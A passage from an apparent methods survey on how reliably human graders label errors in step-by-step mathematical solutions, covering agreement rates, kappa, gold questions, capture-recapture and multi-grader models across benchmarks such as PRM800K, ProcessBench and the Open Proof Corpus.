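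The team then had two graders label the same solutions for 20% of the training problems. It removed 4 of the 21 graders, along with 21% of its labelled data, because they agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. The team reviewed their disagreements and traced most of them to these graders' own errors. This review mattered because a grader who catches errors that everyone else misses can also have a low agreement rate, so a project that doesn't check could remove its best grader.

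The remaining graders agreed on the first error 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. The team measured this on the same double-graded problems it had used to decide whom to remove, which it acknowledges raises the figure slightly. The 92% is still a reasonable estimate of agreement on the labels it kept, but a project that hires the same way and removes nobody should expect lower agreement. If the team paired graders at random, about 38% of the pairs included someone it later removed. Those pairs agreed less than 75% of the time, so overall agreement before the removals was probably below 86%.

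The second figure comes from the team's evaluation of its finished models. Two graders read each solution and this time judged only whether the whole solution was correct. Kappa was just 0.34, even though they agreed on 87% of solutions, not far below the earlier 92%.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the solutions. The training set included many solutions with wrong final answers, which often contain a clear mistake. The evaluation set contained only solutions with right final answers, where it can be harder to tell whether a step is wrong. This is plausible, but the graders' tasks also differed. Two people guessing where an error is will rarely pick the same step, and the published figures imply a chance agreement of only about 6% (because of rounding, it could be as high as about 12%). Chance agreement is much higher on a yes-or-no question about mostly correct solutions.

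### What 87% agreement can hide

We can estimate how often each grader rejected a solution from their agreement rate (0.87) and kappa (0.34). The kappa formula gives 0.34 = (0.87 − p_e) / (1 − p_e), so the chance agreement p_e is about 0.80. Suppose both graders find an error in the same share f of solutions. By chance, they would both reject a solution with probability f² and both pass it with probability (1 − f)². These probabilities add up to 0.80 when each grader rejects about 11% of solutions.

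The graders disagree on 13% of solutions, or 130 in 1,000. Each grader rejects 111, so each rejects 65 that the other accepts, and they both reject the remaining 111 − 65 = 46.

| | Second grader passes it | Second grader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes it | 824 | 65 |
| First grader rejects it | 65 | 46 |

When one grader rejects a solution, the other also rejects it in only 46 of 111 cases, or about 41% of the time. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this because both graders passed 824 of the 870 solutions they agreed on. A grader who passed every solution without reading it would agree with either of them on 89% of solutions, while they agree with each other on 87%.

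The assumption of equal rejection rates may not be exactly right, but the same paper allows a more direct check. For each of ten models, it gives the share of solutions that both graders rejected and the share that at least one rejected. Averaged over the models, a grader rejected 8.0% of solutions and both graders rejected 2.4%, so the overlap was about 30%. It isn't clear why this is lower than the earlier estimate of 41%, but on either estimate, when one grader rejected a solution, the other usually did not.

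The graders' rejections overlapped least for the best models. The graders agreed on 93% of solutions from the model with the lowest process error rate, 3.4%, but they never rejected the same one. For each of the five models with the lowest rates, the graders agreed in rejecting at most 0.6% of solutions, or about one in a test of 200. The ranking of these five models therefore depends almost entirely on errors that only one grader reported. Uesato and colleagues warn that these rates are noisy.

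These figures don't show which grader was right. The table would look the same whether all 130 disputed solutions contained errors that one grader missed or all 130 were sound and one grader wrongly rejected them.

### Why kappa changes when the graders don't

Kappa revealed a problem that the agreement rate did not, but it can also fall when graders are no less accurate than before. Suppose two graders each reject 80% of flawed solutions and 5% of flawless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the solutions are flawed, the graders agree 79% of the time and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% are flawed, agreement rises to 89% but kappa falls to 0.33.

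Kappa falls because most rejections are now mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, each grader correctly rejects 40 of them and wrongly rejects about 48 of the rest. The two graders seldom make the same wrong rejection, so when one rejects a solution, the other also rejects it only 39% of the time. When half of the solutions were flawed, the figure was 76%.

These hypothetical graders produce figures close to those from Uesato's evaluation, which suggests that kappa could be low in large part because errors are rare in solutions with correct answers. The errors could also have been subtler, as the team says. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

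Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes studies that varied how common each outcome was and how accurate the evaluators were. In these studies, the paradox arose when one outcome was very common or when the evaluators differed a lot in how they classified cases. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* summarises the case against kappa. If two raters call most cases positive because most cases are positive, kappa discounts their agreement as though they might have been guessing, which is an unrealistic model of how people rate things.

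This is a fair complaint, and other coefficients avoid the problem. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several of them on invented data. In one scenario, where the raters agree only on cases in a single category, kappa is negative, while a coefficient called AC1 stays very close to the raw agreement rate. The same pattern appears in real data for solutions from Uesato's best model. AC1 would be about 0.93 even though the two graders hadn't found a single error in common, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

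For step grading, kappa's tendency to understate agreement is probably the smaller problem, because projects pay graders to find errors, and graders easily agree about sound steps. A better solution is to publish the four counts, as in the table above, so that readers can calculate any measure they want. With more than two labels, it also helps to measure agreement on each label separately. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends this for kappa, since the overall figure can hide poor agreement on one category. In PRM800K, for example, graders could agree well on positive and negative steps but hardly at all on neutral ones.

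### Agreement on harder problems

Zheng and colleagues recorded how many graders they needed for ProcessBench but didn't publish a kappa. Three experts first graded each solution by marking its first error or passing it. If all three agreed, the label was final. Otherwise, the team added a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution.

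| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions: first three graders agreed | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Flawed solutions: needed a fourth grader | 21.3% | 24.4% | 24.1% | 25.6% |
| Flawed solutions: needed a fifth grader | 12.1% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| Flawless solutions: first three graders agreed | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Flawless solutions: needed a fourth grader | 3.6% | 4.7% | 9.1% | 13.7% |
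| Flawless solutions: needed a fifth grader | 0.5% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Right-answer solutions with a process error | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the two sets with Olympiad-level problems. Agreement falls steadily as the problems get harder, for both flawed and flawless solutions. More than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed a fifth expert, so two of the five experts disagreed with the final label.

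Experts also agreed much less about flawed solutions than flawless ones, although the comparison isn't quite fair because two graders who both reject a solution can still disagree about which step is wrong. The published percentages don't separate these disagreements from those about whether there was an error at all.

The percentages leave out the solutions that the team discarded, about 30% of all those it graded. On nearly all of these, no three graders agreed. The first three graders agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 remaining solutions, but this falls to about 46% when the discarded solutions are included. The graders had doctoral-level mathematics, had passed an exam and had reference solutions in front of them.

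The bottom row of the table also depends on these labels. Process errors in right-answer solutions become more common as agreement falls, so human readers agree least on the solutions that most need them. Discarding disputed solutions could have raised or lowered the 51.8% figure, depending on whether most of them were flawed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards may have removed particularly hard problems and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

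The team also discarded fewer than 1% of solutions because the graders found no error even though the final answer was wrong. Unless the reference answer was mistaken, the graders who agreed on these solutions had all missed an error.

### Agreement on research-level proofs

In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) tested models on research-level questions that mathematicians had written in their own fields. The person who wrote a question normally grades the answers to it, scoring each proof from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution) and marking which of eight descriptions apply, such as "incorrect logic". To check the grading system, the team had several people independently grade answers to 43 of the questions and compared their grades in pairs.

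The two graders gave exactly the same score in 56.2% of the 144 pairs, and their scores were at most one point apart in 89.6%. The paper's main text describes agreement on the score as high, at about 90%, which matches the more lenient figure. Being within one point isn't very demanding on a scale with four scores, since two graders who each picked a score at random would manage it 62.5% of the time. One point is also the difference between major progress and a complete solution, and the share of complete solutions is one of the benchmark's main results.

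Agreement varied a lot among the eight descriptions. It was 93.7% on whether the end result was correct and 81.5% on whether the model had understood the problem, but only 74.4% on invented facts, 70.4% on calculation errors and 66.7% on incorrect logic. The last figure is low for a nearly yes-or-no mark. If both graders used that mark equally often, 66.7% agreement gives a kappa of at most about 0.33, however often that was.

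Schmitt and colleagues attribute the lower figures to diagnosing errors being subjective. That makes sense for "mathematical insight" (68.9%), but whether a calculation is wrong isn't subjective. The graders may have agreed on where a proof failed but disagreed about whether to call it a calculation error or a logical one, as the experts in GTBench did with their failure types. Or one of them may have missed the error.

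The team found that the second grader sometimes marked a correct solution as wrong because they didn't know that a result cited by the model exists and applies. This is some of the best evidence so far that graders need to know the particular field a proof comes from, since these second graders apparently could read proofs in general. The person who wrote the question is less likely to make this mistake, so the benchmark's scores may be more reliable than the agreement figures suggest. However, only one person normally gives those scores, and the check didn't measure how reliable the question writers are.

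The 144 pairs also contain less information than 144 independent comparisons would. Four people who grade the same answer produce six pairs, and one person's mistake can affect three of them.

### Collecting the labels

Agreement between graders is informative only if the second grader can't see the first one's label. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a language model classified the errors in 60 planned workflows, then three human reviewers checked its labels, and all three confirmed every one. The paper rightly does not call this an agreement rate, because the reviewers were judging existing labels and might have chosen different ones without seeing them.

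The same caution applies to projects that grade once and then review. Pandit and colleagues had 52 graders, who spent an average of 90 minutes grading a solution and 63 minutes reviewing one. Their three rounds of review were probably a good way to get accurate labels, but the final consensus can't show how much independent graders would have agreed.

*EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about short steps in videos, has a sensible procedure for measuring agreement that a mathematics project could copy. The team chose 756 of its 3,014 steps before seeing any results, so it couldn't favour easy ones. Three reviewers who hadn't worked on the original labels then judged every chosen step independently. The team calculated agreement from these first verdicts, before anyone settled the differences.

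The number of solutions to double grade depends on how many contain errors. At the rejection rate in Uesato's evaluation, each grader would reject about 11 of 100 solutions, and about 5 would be rejected by both. A sample this small is compatible with a true overlap anywhere from about 17% to 77%. For each grader to reject 100 solutions, the project would need about 900. It could save money by double grading more of the solutions where it expects errors, but it would have to report those separately because a different mix of solutions changes kappa.

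Averages over many graders can also hide large differences between them. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) had eight people judge reasoning steps for relevance, arithmetic, consistency and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely between pairs of graders, even on arithmetic. The paper suggests that people have different reasoning styles, but that can't easily explain a disagreement about whether a sum is right. A few careless graders could explain it, and Uesato and colleagues found that their graders tended to have either high or low agreement, with few in between. Publishing each grader's agreement rate would help show whether a few graders are unreliable or everyone finds the task hard.

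Instructions can also raise agreement. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people labelled errors in the steps of puzzle solutions, and each pair agreed 89% to 93% of the time. They were instructed to lean towards marking an error when unsure. A shared default makes unsure graders more likely to give the same label, whether or not it is right.

### Choosing what to count

*CrowdMath* (2026), a dataset of online research discussions, shows how much an agreement rate can depend on which items are counted. Two experts sorted 298 posts into types such as proofs, questions and erroneous claims, and most posts fitted none of them. The experts agreed on 294 posts, or 98.7%. Among the 20 posts that at least one expert gave a type, they agreed on 16, or 80%, with the same four disagreements. Kappa falls less, from 0.89 to 0.79. The paper reports all of these numbers, as more projects should.

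A project can also honestly report different agreement rates for the same step labels, depending on what it compares. Suppose one grader marks step 4 of a ten-step solution as the first error and another marks step 5. Under Uesato's convention, every step from the first error onwards is incorrect, so the graders agree on nine of the ten step labels, or 90%. Their agreement is 0% on the location of the first error and 100% on whether the solution is flawed.

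Filtering solutions before measuring agreement is harder for readers to notice. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers models' reasoning about audio, two language models first labelled the steps. Two people then independently reviewed 200 solutions on which the models had agreed completely, and the two people agreed on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time. This suggests that the labels for those solutions are good, but it doesn't show how well people agree on solutions where the models disagreed, and people would presumably disagree on those too.

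Low agreement between graders can also make the best score a model could achieve look lower than it is. For *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two expert mathematics teachers judged 150 pieces of handwritten student work and agreed on about 76%, with a weighted kappa of 0.45. The paper suggests that a kappa of 0.45 to 0.50 may be close to the best a model can achieve. But a third rater settled nearly all the disagreements, and only about 10 to 20 items were really ambiguous, so a model could match the settled labels much more closely than the first two teachers matched each other.

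### Comparing the published figures

| Source | What graders judged | Graders | Agreement | Filtering before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training | First error, grade-school problems | Pairs from a screened pool | 92%, kappa 0.915 | Removed 4 of 21 graders for low agreement |
| Uesato and colleagues, evaluation | Whether the whole solution is correct, grade-school problems | Two per solution | 87%, kappa 0.34 | Kept only solutions with right answers |
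| Zheng and colleagues | First error, grade-school to Olympiad problems | Three to five doctoral-level experts | First three agreed on 48–67% of flawed and 80–96% of flawless solutions | Discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement |
| Schmitt and colleagues, score | Progress from 0 to 3, research-level proofs | Mathematicians, 144 pairs | 56.2% exact, 89.6% within one point | None mentioned |
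| Schmitt and colleagues, descriptions | Whether a description applies, same proofs | Same pairs | 93.7% on end result, 66.7% on incorrect logic | None mentioned |
| *CrowdMath* | Type of post | Two experts | 98.7% of all posts, 80% of posts that either expert labelled | Second figure omits 278 posts |
| *AudioProcessBench* | Position of errors | Two people | Over 95% | Kept only solutions on which two models agreed |
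| *Seeing the Big Picture* | Student work | Two mathematics teachers | 76%, weighted kappa 0.45 | None, since both rated every item |

The figures in this table, 56.2% for research mathematicians and 92% for screened general graders, don't show that the mathematicians are less reliable, because the two groups were measured under different conditions. The mathematicians had to choose the same one of four scores for a long, difficult proof. The general graders looked for one mistake in about six lines of school arithmetic, after the team had removed the graders who disagreed most.

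Zheng's percentages aren't comparable with the others either, because they measure agreement among three people, who all agree less often than two do. If all three agree on 66% of solutions, the average agreement between two of them is between 66% and 77%. The task and the share of solutions with errors both changed between Uesato's two kappas, so the difference doesn't show that the same people became worse at grading.

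Agreement figures are safer to compare within a project than between projects. Zheng and colleagues used the same procedure for all four problem sets, so the fall in agreement from GSM8K to Omni-MATH is probably real. It may be understated if the team discarded more of the hard solutions. Schmitt's agreement figures for the eight descriptions come from the same graders and proofs, but percentage agreement still tends to be higher for descriptions that almost always or almost never apply. Two graders will agree more often about a rare kind of error than a common one, even if they are equally bad at spotting both.

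## Estimating how often graders miss or invent errors

Even if graders agree on 90% of solutions, researchers can't tell from that how many labels are wrong, because two graders who make the same mistake count as agreeing. To estimate accuracy, researchers need either an assumption about how graders make mistakes or some items whose correct labels they already know. The choice of method can affect the estimated error rate as much as the graders' actual accuracy does.

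### An error rate from double grading

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) estimated how often people make mistakes when grading model-written proofs. The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. The 13 graders had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Over four weeks, they marked each proof correct or incorrect with a short justification, and they marked 43% correct.

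The graders had official solutions where these existed, and guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could contain. They could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, but did so for fewer than 3% of proofs.

A second grader labelled about 10% of the proofs, and the two graders agreed on 90.4% of these. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements to see whether they came from misunderstandings, ambiguous instructions or oversights. Most came from errors that one grader had overlooked, so better instructions wouldn't have prevented them.

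To turn agreement into an error rate, Dekoninck and colleagues assume that each grader mislabels a share p of the proofs, independently of the other. With only two possible labels, the graders agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or when both are wrong, which has probability p². So

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.048 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.05. The other solution is p ≈ 0.95, because graders who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. The team concludes that the labels contain little noise.

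### What the 5% assumes

Most of the estimated 5% error rate doesn't depend on the independence assumption. When two graders disagree about whether a proof is correct, one of them must be wrong. They disagreed on 9.6% of the double-graded proofs, so the average grader was wrong on at least half that share, or 4.8%. The equation adds only about 0.3 percentage points for proofs that both graders mislabelled, and that addition can't be checked against the agreement rate.

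That addition is too small if graders struggle with the same proofs. Suppose every grader guesses on the same 19% of proofs and labels the rest correctly. They will disagree on half of the proofs they guess on, so they will agree on 90.5% of all proofs, almost exactly the published figure. But each grader will mislabel 9.5% of all proofs, nearly twice the published estimate. Differences in difficulty always make the true error rate higher than the estimate, so 5% is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

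Errors that no grader can see don't affect agreement. If 250 of the 5,062 proofs contained such errors, the graders could still agree 90.4% of the time while about 10% of the labels were wrong.

The two graders may also have missed the same errors because they saw the same summaries. After several hundred proofs, the team added summaries by a language model, o4-mini, that flagged possible problems in each proof. If both graders relied on a summary that left out an error, both might overlook it. The team found no significant change in how much the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the graders became more likely to miss the same errors.

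The equation also treats misses and false alarms as equally likely. Suppose instead that graders never raise false alarms. They can then disagree only about the 57% of proofs that are wrong, when one grader misses the error and the other catches it. If each grader misses a share m of the wrong proofs, then

0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096

and m is about 0.09. If graders never miss errors, all their disagreements must come from the 43% of proofs that are correct, and the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 13%.

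All of these rates fit the same 90.4% agreement. The coordinator's review favours the version with 9% misses, because it traced most disagreements to overlooked errors. For a project that wants to catch errors, this is a more useful figure than 5%, since it means that about one wrong proof in eleven gets through. (The 57% is the graders' own count. If they missed errors but never invented any, the true share of wrong proofs was nearer 62%, and the miss rate falls slightly, to 8.4%.)

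Only about 500 proofs had two graders, so the agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 93%, which gives error rates from 3.6% to 6.5%. The double-graded proofs may also have been easier to agree on than most. Graders could abstain from the proofs they found hardest. Some of the 500 may also come from a pilot phase, in which four experienced graders worked through about 300 proofs under close supervision. The team double graded around 35% of these, which would be about a fifth of the 500.

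### Finding the right step

The 5% is an error rate for whole proofs, and step labels can be much less accurate. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a grader with a mathematics doctorate or similar qualifications labelled 600 model-written solutions to university-level problems, and a second grader independently labelled 180 of them. They agreed on whether a solution was acceptable 89.4% of the time (kappa 0.771). Applying the equation from the Open Proof Corpus to that agreement rate gives an error rate of 5.6%.

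But when both graders rejected a solution, they chose the same step as the first error only 52.8% of the time. If each grader independently picks the right step with probability r, and two wrong picks never match, then r² = 0.528 and r is about 0.73. A grader who knows that a solution is flawed would therefore misplace the first error about 27% of the time. If wrong picks sometimes match, or if some errors are harder to locate than others, the true error rate is higher.

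The two graders' choices were at most one step apart in 76.9% of cases, so many of the misplaced errors were close to the right step. Some of these near misses may have occurred because a program split solutions without numbered steps at blank lines, and graders could reasonably disagree about which of two neighbouring paragraphs contained a mistake. Under a first-error rule, marking the error one step away from where it occurs still produces at least one wrong label.

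### Is GPT-5 as accurate as a person?

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested language models as graders on 292 proofs from the corpus. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 89.3% of the time in a single attempt and 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. Comparing these scores with the human graders' 90.4%, the team concludes that GPT-5 is on par with humans.

This is fair in one respect, because GPT-5 matched a person's label about as often as a second person did. The 0.4-point difference is about one proof in 292, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is better. But 90.4% is how often two graders agreed, and their accuracy would be about 95% by the team's own estimate. GPT-5's accuracy isn't necessarily 90.8% either, because some of the labels it was tested against are wrong.

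If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader will score only about 95%, because it will disagree with every wrong label. If GPT-5's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, its score of 90.8% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 95%, about the same as the graders'.

The graders' and GPT-5's mistakes may well be related, though, since people and models could both miss subtle errors. The published score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 86%, if GPT-5 repeated every wrong label, to about 96%, if it contradicted every one.

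An expert could narrow the range by rereading the 27 or so proofs on which GPT-5 and the human label disagree, to see how many of GPT-5's apparent mistakes are really mistakes in the labels. This wouldn't find the proofs on which GPT-5 and the label are both wrong.

### Gold questions

Gold questions let a project compare each grader with a settled label, so it doesn't have to assume that two graders make independent mistakes. This method relies instead on the settled labels being right and on the gold questions resembling the rest of the work.

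For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues made gold questions by marking which steps in a solution a grader could reasonably call incorrect. Before the main phase of labelling, each grader had to answer 30 of these questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. If each answer is marked simply right or wrong, passing takes at least 23 right answers. The test was introduced after an earlier phase that produced about 5% of the labels.

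Uesato's candidates had to grade only three of four solutions correctly. The table shows how likely graders of different abilities are to pass each test, assuming a given grader has the same chance of getting each question right.

| Grader's true accuracy | Passes with 3 of 4 | Passes with 23 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 4% |
| 75% | 74% | 51% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Almost half of the graders who are right only 60% of the time pass the short test. Nearly all of them fail the longer test, which also rejects fewer good graders.

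Lightman and colleagues kept testing the graders after hiring them. In each of the ten rounds of the main phase, they mixed 10 to 20 gold questions at random into the graders' work. They removed graders whose work slipped too far and used common mistakes to prepare teaching material. These checks probably improved the labels, but the team's description gives no accuracy figure for the graders who stayed, so it doesn't show how good PRM800K's labels are.

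Gold questions are more useful for catching bad graders than for measuring how accurate good ones are. A grader who gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%. If a grader misses about 20% of errors, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes around 250 flawed solutions. A project can more easily estimate the average miss rate across all its graders, for example by giving 25 graders ten flawed solutions each. The project also needs some flawless solutions to catch false alarms.

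### Why agreed gold questions are too easy

Projects often choose gold questions on which several experts agree. This keeps dubious labels out of the test, but it also leaves out errors that experts tend to miss.

Suppose 70% of errors are clear, so readers miss them 5% of the time, and the other 30% are subtle, so readers miss them half the time. The overall miss rate is 18.5%. Now suppose a project uses an error as a gold question only if three readers all find it. About 86% of the clear errors pass this filter, but only 12.5% of the subtle ones, so subtle errors make up 6% of the gold questions. Graders who miss 18.5% of the errors in their ordinary work will miss about 8% of the errors in the gold questions.

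People who score well on a qualifying test can still disagree often on the real task, as happened in a literature survey outside mathematics. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), 32 people classified research papers after passing a 100-item test with scores of 95% to 98%. On the real papers, they agreed only 74.3% of the time on one question, about how a paper's evidence related to its claims. The test items may have been easier to classify than the real papers.

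A test can also contain too many contested cases. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a study of changes in policy texts, these made up 16 of the 30 test items, and the graders agreed poorly with the settled labels. Those labels came from an earlier, looser set of rules that treated exactly these cases differently, so the poor agreement doesn't mean the graders were careless. A project that tightens its definition of an error has to relabel its gold questions too.

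Some projects use the graders' own consensus as the settled label. Liang and colleagues did this when they excluded graders with less than 90% accuracy. Like removing graders for low agreement, excluding them this way can penalise someone who notices errors that everyone else misses.

Planting errors avoids the need for consensus, because whoever inserts an error knows where it is even if no reader can find it. The planted errors have to resemble the ones models make, which is hard to guarantee, so it helps to plant several kinds.

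Recent experiments with planted errors have mostly tested models. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. *FLAWS* (2025) also inserted errors into scientific papers, but people only judged whether models had found the errors, and they disagreed on 32 of 285 judgements. No published study seems to have planted errors in the steps of mathematical solutions and counted how many human graders catch.

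### An expert check with settled labels

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, came closer to measuring human accuracy directly. Their test set, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks. In the math task, the model had to write a word problem that met several requirements and then solve it. One expert labelled each response and another verified the label. They then had experts judge 35 responses from each of the six combinations of model and task, and compared these judgments with the verified labels.

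The experts' average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of rejected responses that contain an error, with recall, the share of flawed responses that the grader rejects. The miss rate is one minus recall.

The experts did worse on mathematics than their average suggests. On GPT-4's answers to word problems, their precision was 100% but their recall was only 81.8%, which is consistent with raising no false alarms but missing 4 of 22 flawed responses. With so few responses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 39%. Across the three tasks, the experts missed about 12% of GPT-4's flawed responses but hardly any of Llama's.

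GPT-4 was the stronger model, so its errors may have been subtler. If errors keep getting subtler as models improve, a miss rate measured on an older model's solutions will underestimate the rate for a newer model's.

The experts checked whole responses, and Kamoi and colleagues designed the tasks so that errors would be objective and people could find them without specialist knowledge. The reference labels also came from people who followed the same instructions, so an error that the original experts missed would count against anyone who caught it later. An F1 of 95.7 is therefore good evidence of how well people find clear errors in short texts, but it may overstate how well they would find errors in a long proof.

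### Estimating missed errors from overlap

A project can also use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors its graders missed, which doesn't require gold questions. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. In *Probabilities in Proofreading*, Polya (1976) applied the same idea to two people who proofread a book independently.

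Suppose one grader finds 12 errors in a batch of solutions, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first grader found 8 of the 10 errors the second grader found, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the errors, the total is 12 / 0.8 = 15. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same estimate, 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the graders found 14 different errors, so they missed about one. The second grader found an estimated 10 of the 15 errors, or 67%.

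The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the graders had shared 6 errors instead of 8, the estimated total would be 20.

Polya calls it essential to assume that the readers notice errors independently. Graders don't meet this condition if they find the same errors easy and the same errors hard. Suppose a batch contains 10 clear errors, which each of two graders catches 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each grader finds 11 errors, 8.5 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14, but there are really 20. The graders look more thorough than they are because the errors they both find are almost entirely clear ones.

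Studies of code inspection found this bias in practice. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) reports that a correction based on past experience improved the estimates. A step-labelling project could make a similar correction by planting some errors and measuring how far its estimates tend to fall short.

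False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 2 of the first grader's 12 reported errors were actually correct steps, she found only 10 errors, and the estimated total falls from 15 to 12.5. Someone therefore has to check the reported errors before calculating the total.

This check matters in Uesato's evaluation, where the average grader rejected 8.0% of solutions and both graders rejected 2.4%. If every rejection was right, the overlap method puts the true share of flawed solutions at 0.08 × 0.08 / 0.024, or about 27%. If only the shared rejections were right, and the graders missed no flawed solutions, the share is 2.4%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, but the counts alone aren't enough to estimate it more precisely.

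When graders are told to mark only the first error in a solution, they don't report later ones. The safest approach is therefore to count flawed solutions rather than individual errors, and to give a grader credit only for marking the step that an adjudicator confirms as the first error.

### Three or more graders

With two graders, a project can't estimate misses and false alarms separately. The five unknowns are the share of flawed solutions and each grader's miss rate and false alarm rate. Double grading gives only three independent numbers: the shares of solutions that both graders reject, only the first rejects, and only the second rejects. This is why such different error rates fit the Open Proof Corpus. With three graders, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so a project can estimate all the rates.

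The standard way to do this is a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 for working out patients' true answers from conflicting records. It gives each grader her own miss rate and false alarm rate, and combines the graders' labels like this:

P(truth = k | labels) ∝ π_k × ∏ₘ P(grader m's label | truth = k)

Here k is "correct" or "incorrect", and π_k is the share of all steps in that category. ∏ₘ means multiplying over all the graders, and ∝ means that the two results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

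Suppose 10% of steps are incorrect. One careful grader misses 10% of incorrect steps and rejects 2% of correct ones, while two hasty graders each miss 50% and reject 10%. Suppose also that the careful grader rejects a step that both hasty graders pass. For "incorrect", the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225. For "correct", it gives 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0146. The probability that the step is incorrect is therefore 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0146), or about 61%, although a majority vote would pass it.

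These rates aren't known in advance, so a program estimates them in a loop. It starts with a guess about the true labels, such as the majority verdict, and calculates how often each grader disagrees with it. Then it uses those rates in the formula to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model for cases where graders make different kinds of mistakes.

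The model has the same weakness as the overlap method. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each grader behaves consistently and that, once you know the true label, one grader's mistake doesn't help predict another's. If three graders all overlook a missing case, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence that the step is correct and raises its estimates of their accuracy.

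The basic version also ignores that some items are harder than others, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. In an extension called GLAD, a grader's chance of being right depends on both her ability and the item's difficulty. This should help when everyone finds the same steps hard, but GLAD estimates difficulty from the graders' own labels, so it can't identify a hard step that every grader confidently passed.

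Gold questions can make the estimates more reliable. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, held the labels fixed for a trusted subset with five independent annotations per item, and started the loop from each annotator's mistakes on that subset. A mathematics project could do the same with its gold questions, which would ideally include planted errors that its experts would have missed.

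### Rereading what everyone passed

To find mistakes that graders share, somebody has to reread solutions that all of them passed. Adjudication usually skips these, because there is no disagreement to settle.

Fang and colleagues similarly checked a model's grading. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each solution eight times, and human graders then read a sample of the results. The human graders found a substantive error in 7.5% of the solutions where all eight reviews had found no error. The eight reviews came from one model, so they probably missed many of the same errors. Different people's mistakes may overlap less, but nobody can tell how much less from the solutions they disagree about.

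Suppose two graders have both passed the same 4,000 solutions. An expert rereads a random 200 and finds errors in 6, or 3%, which suggests that about 120 of the 4,000 are flawed, with a plausible range of about 55 to 255. Even if the expert had found no errors, there could still be around 60 flawed solutions.

This estimate is too low if the expert misses the same errors as the graders. Giving her more time would help, and so would having her solve each problem before she reads the solution.

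## Combining graders and giving them help

When graders miss errors, a project can pay more people to read each solution or give each reader something that makes errors easier to spot. Both can improve the labels, but each can also make the other less effective.

### What a second and third reader buy

Suppose two graders each miss 30% of incorrect steps and reject 3% of correct ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If a project rejects a step whenever either grader flags it, it accepts an incorrect step only when both miss the error, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But it also rejects a correct step if either grader wrongly flags it, so the false alarm rate rises from 3% to 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%.

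With a majority vote of three, an error gets through when at least two graders miss it. This has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. A false alarm happens when at least two graders reject the same correct step, which has a probability of 0.3%.

The last two columns of the table give the number of wrong labels in 1,000 steps, first when 50 of the steps are incorrect and then when 500 are.

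| Rule for rejecting a step | Misses | False alarms | Wrong labels, 50 errors | Wrong labels, 500 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader flags it | 30% | 3% | 44 | 165 |
| Either of two flags it | 9% | 5.9% | 61 | 75 |
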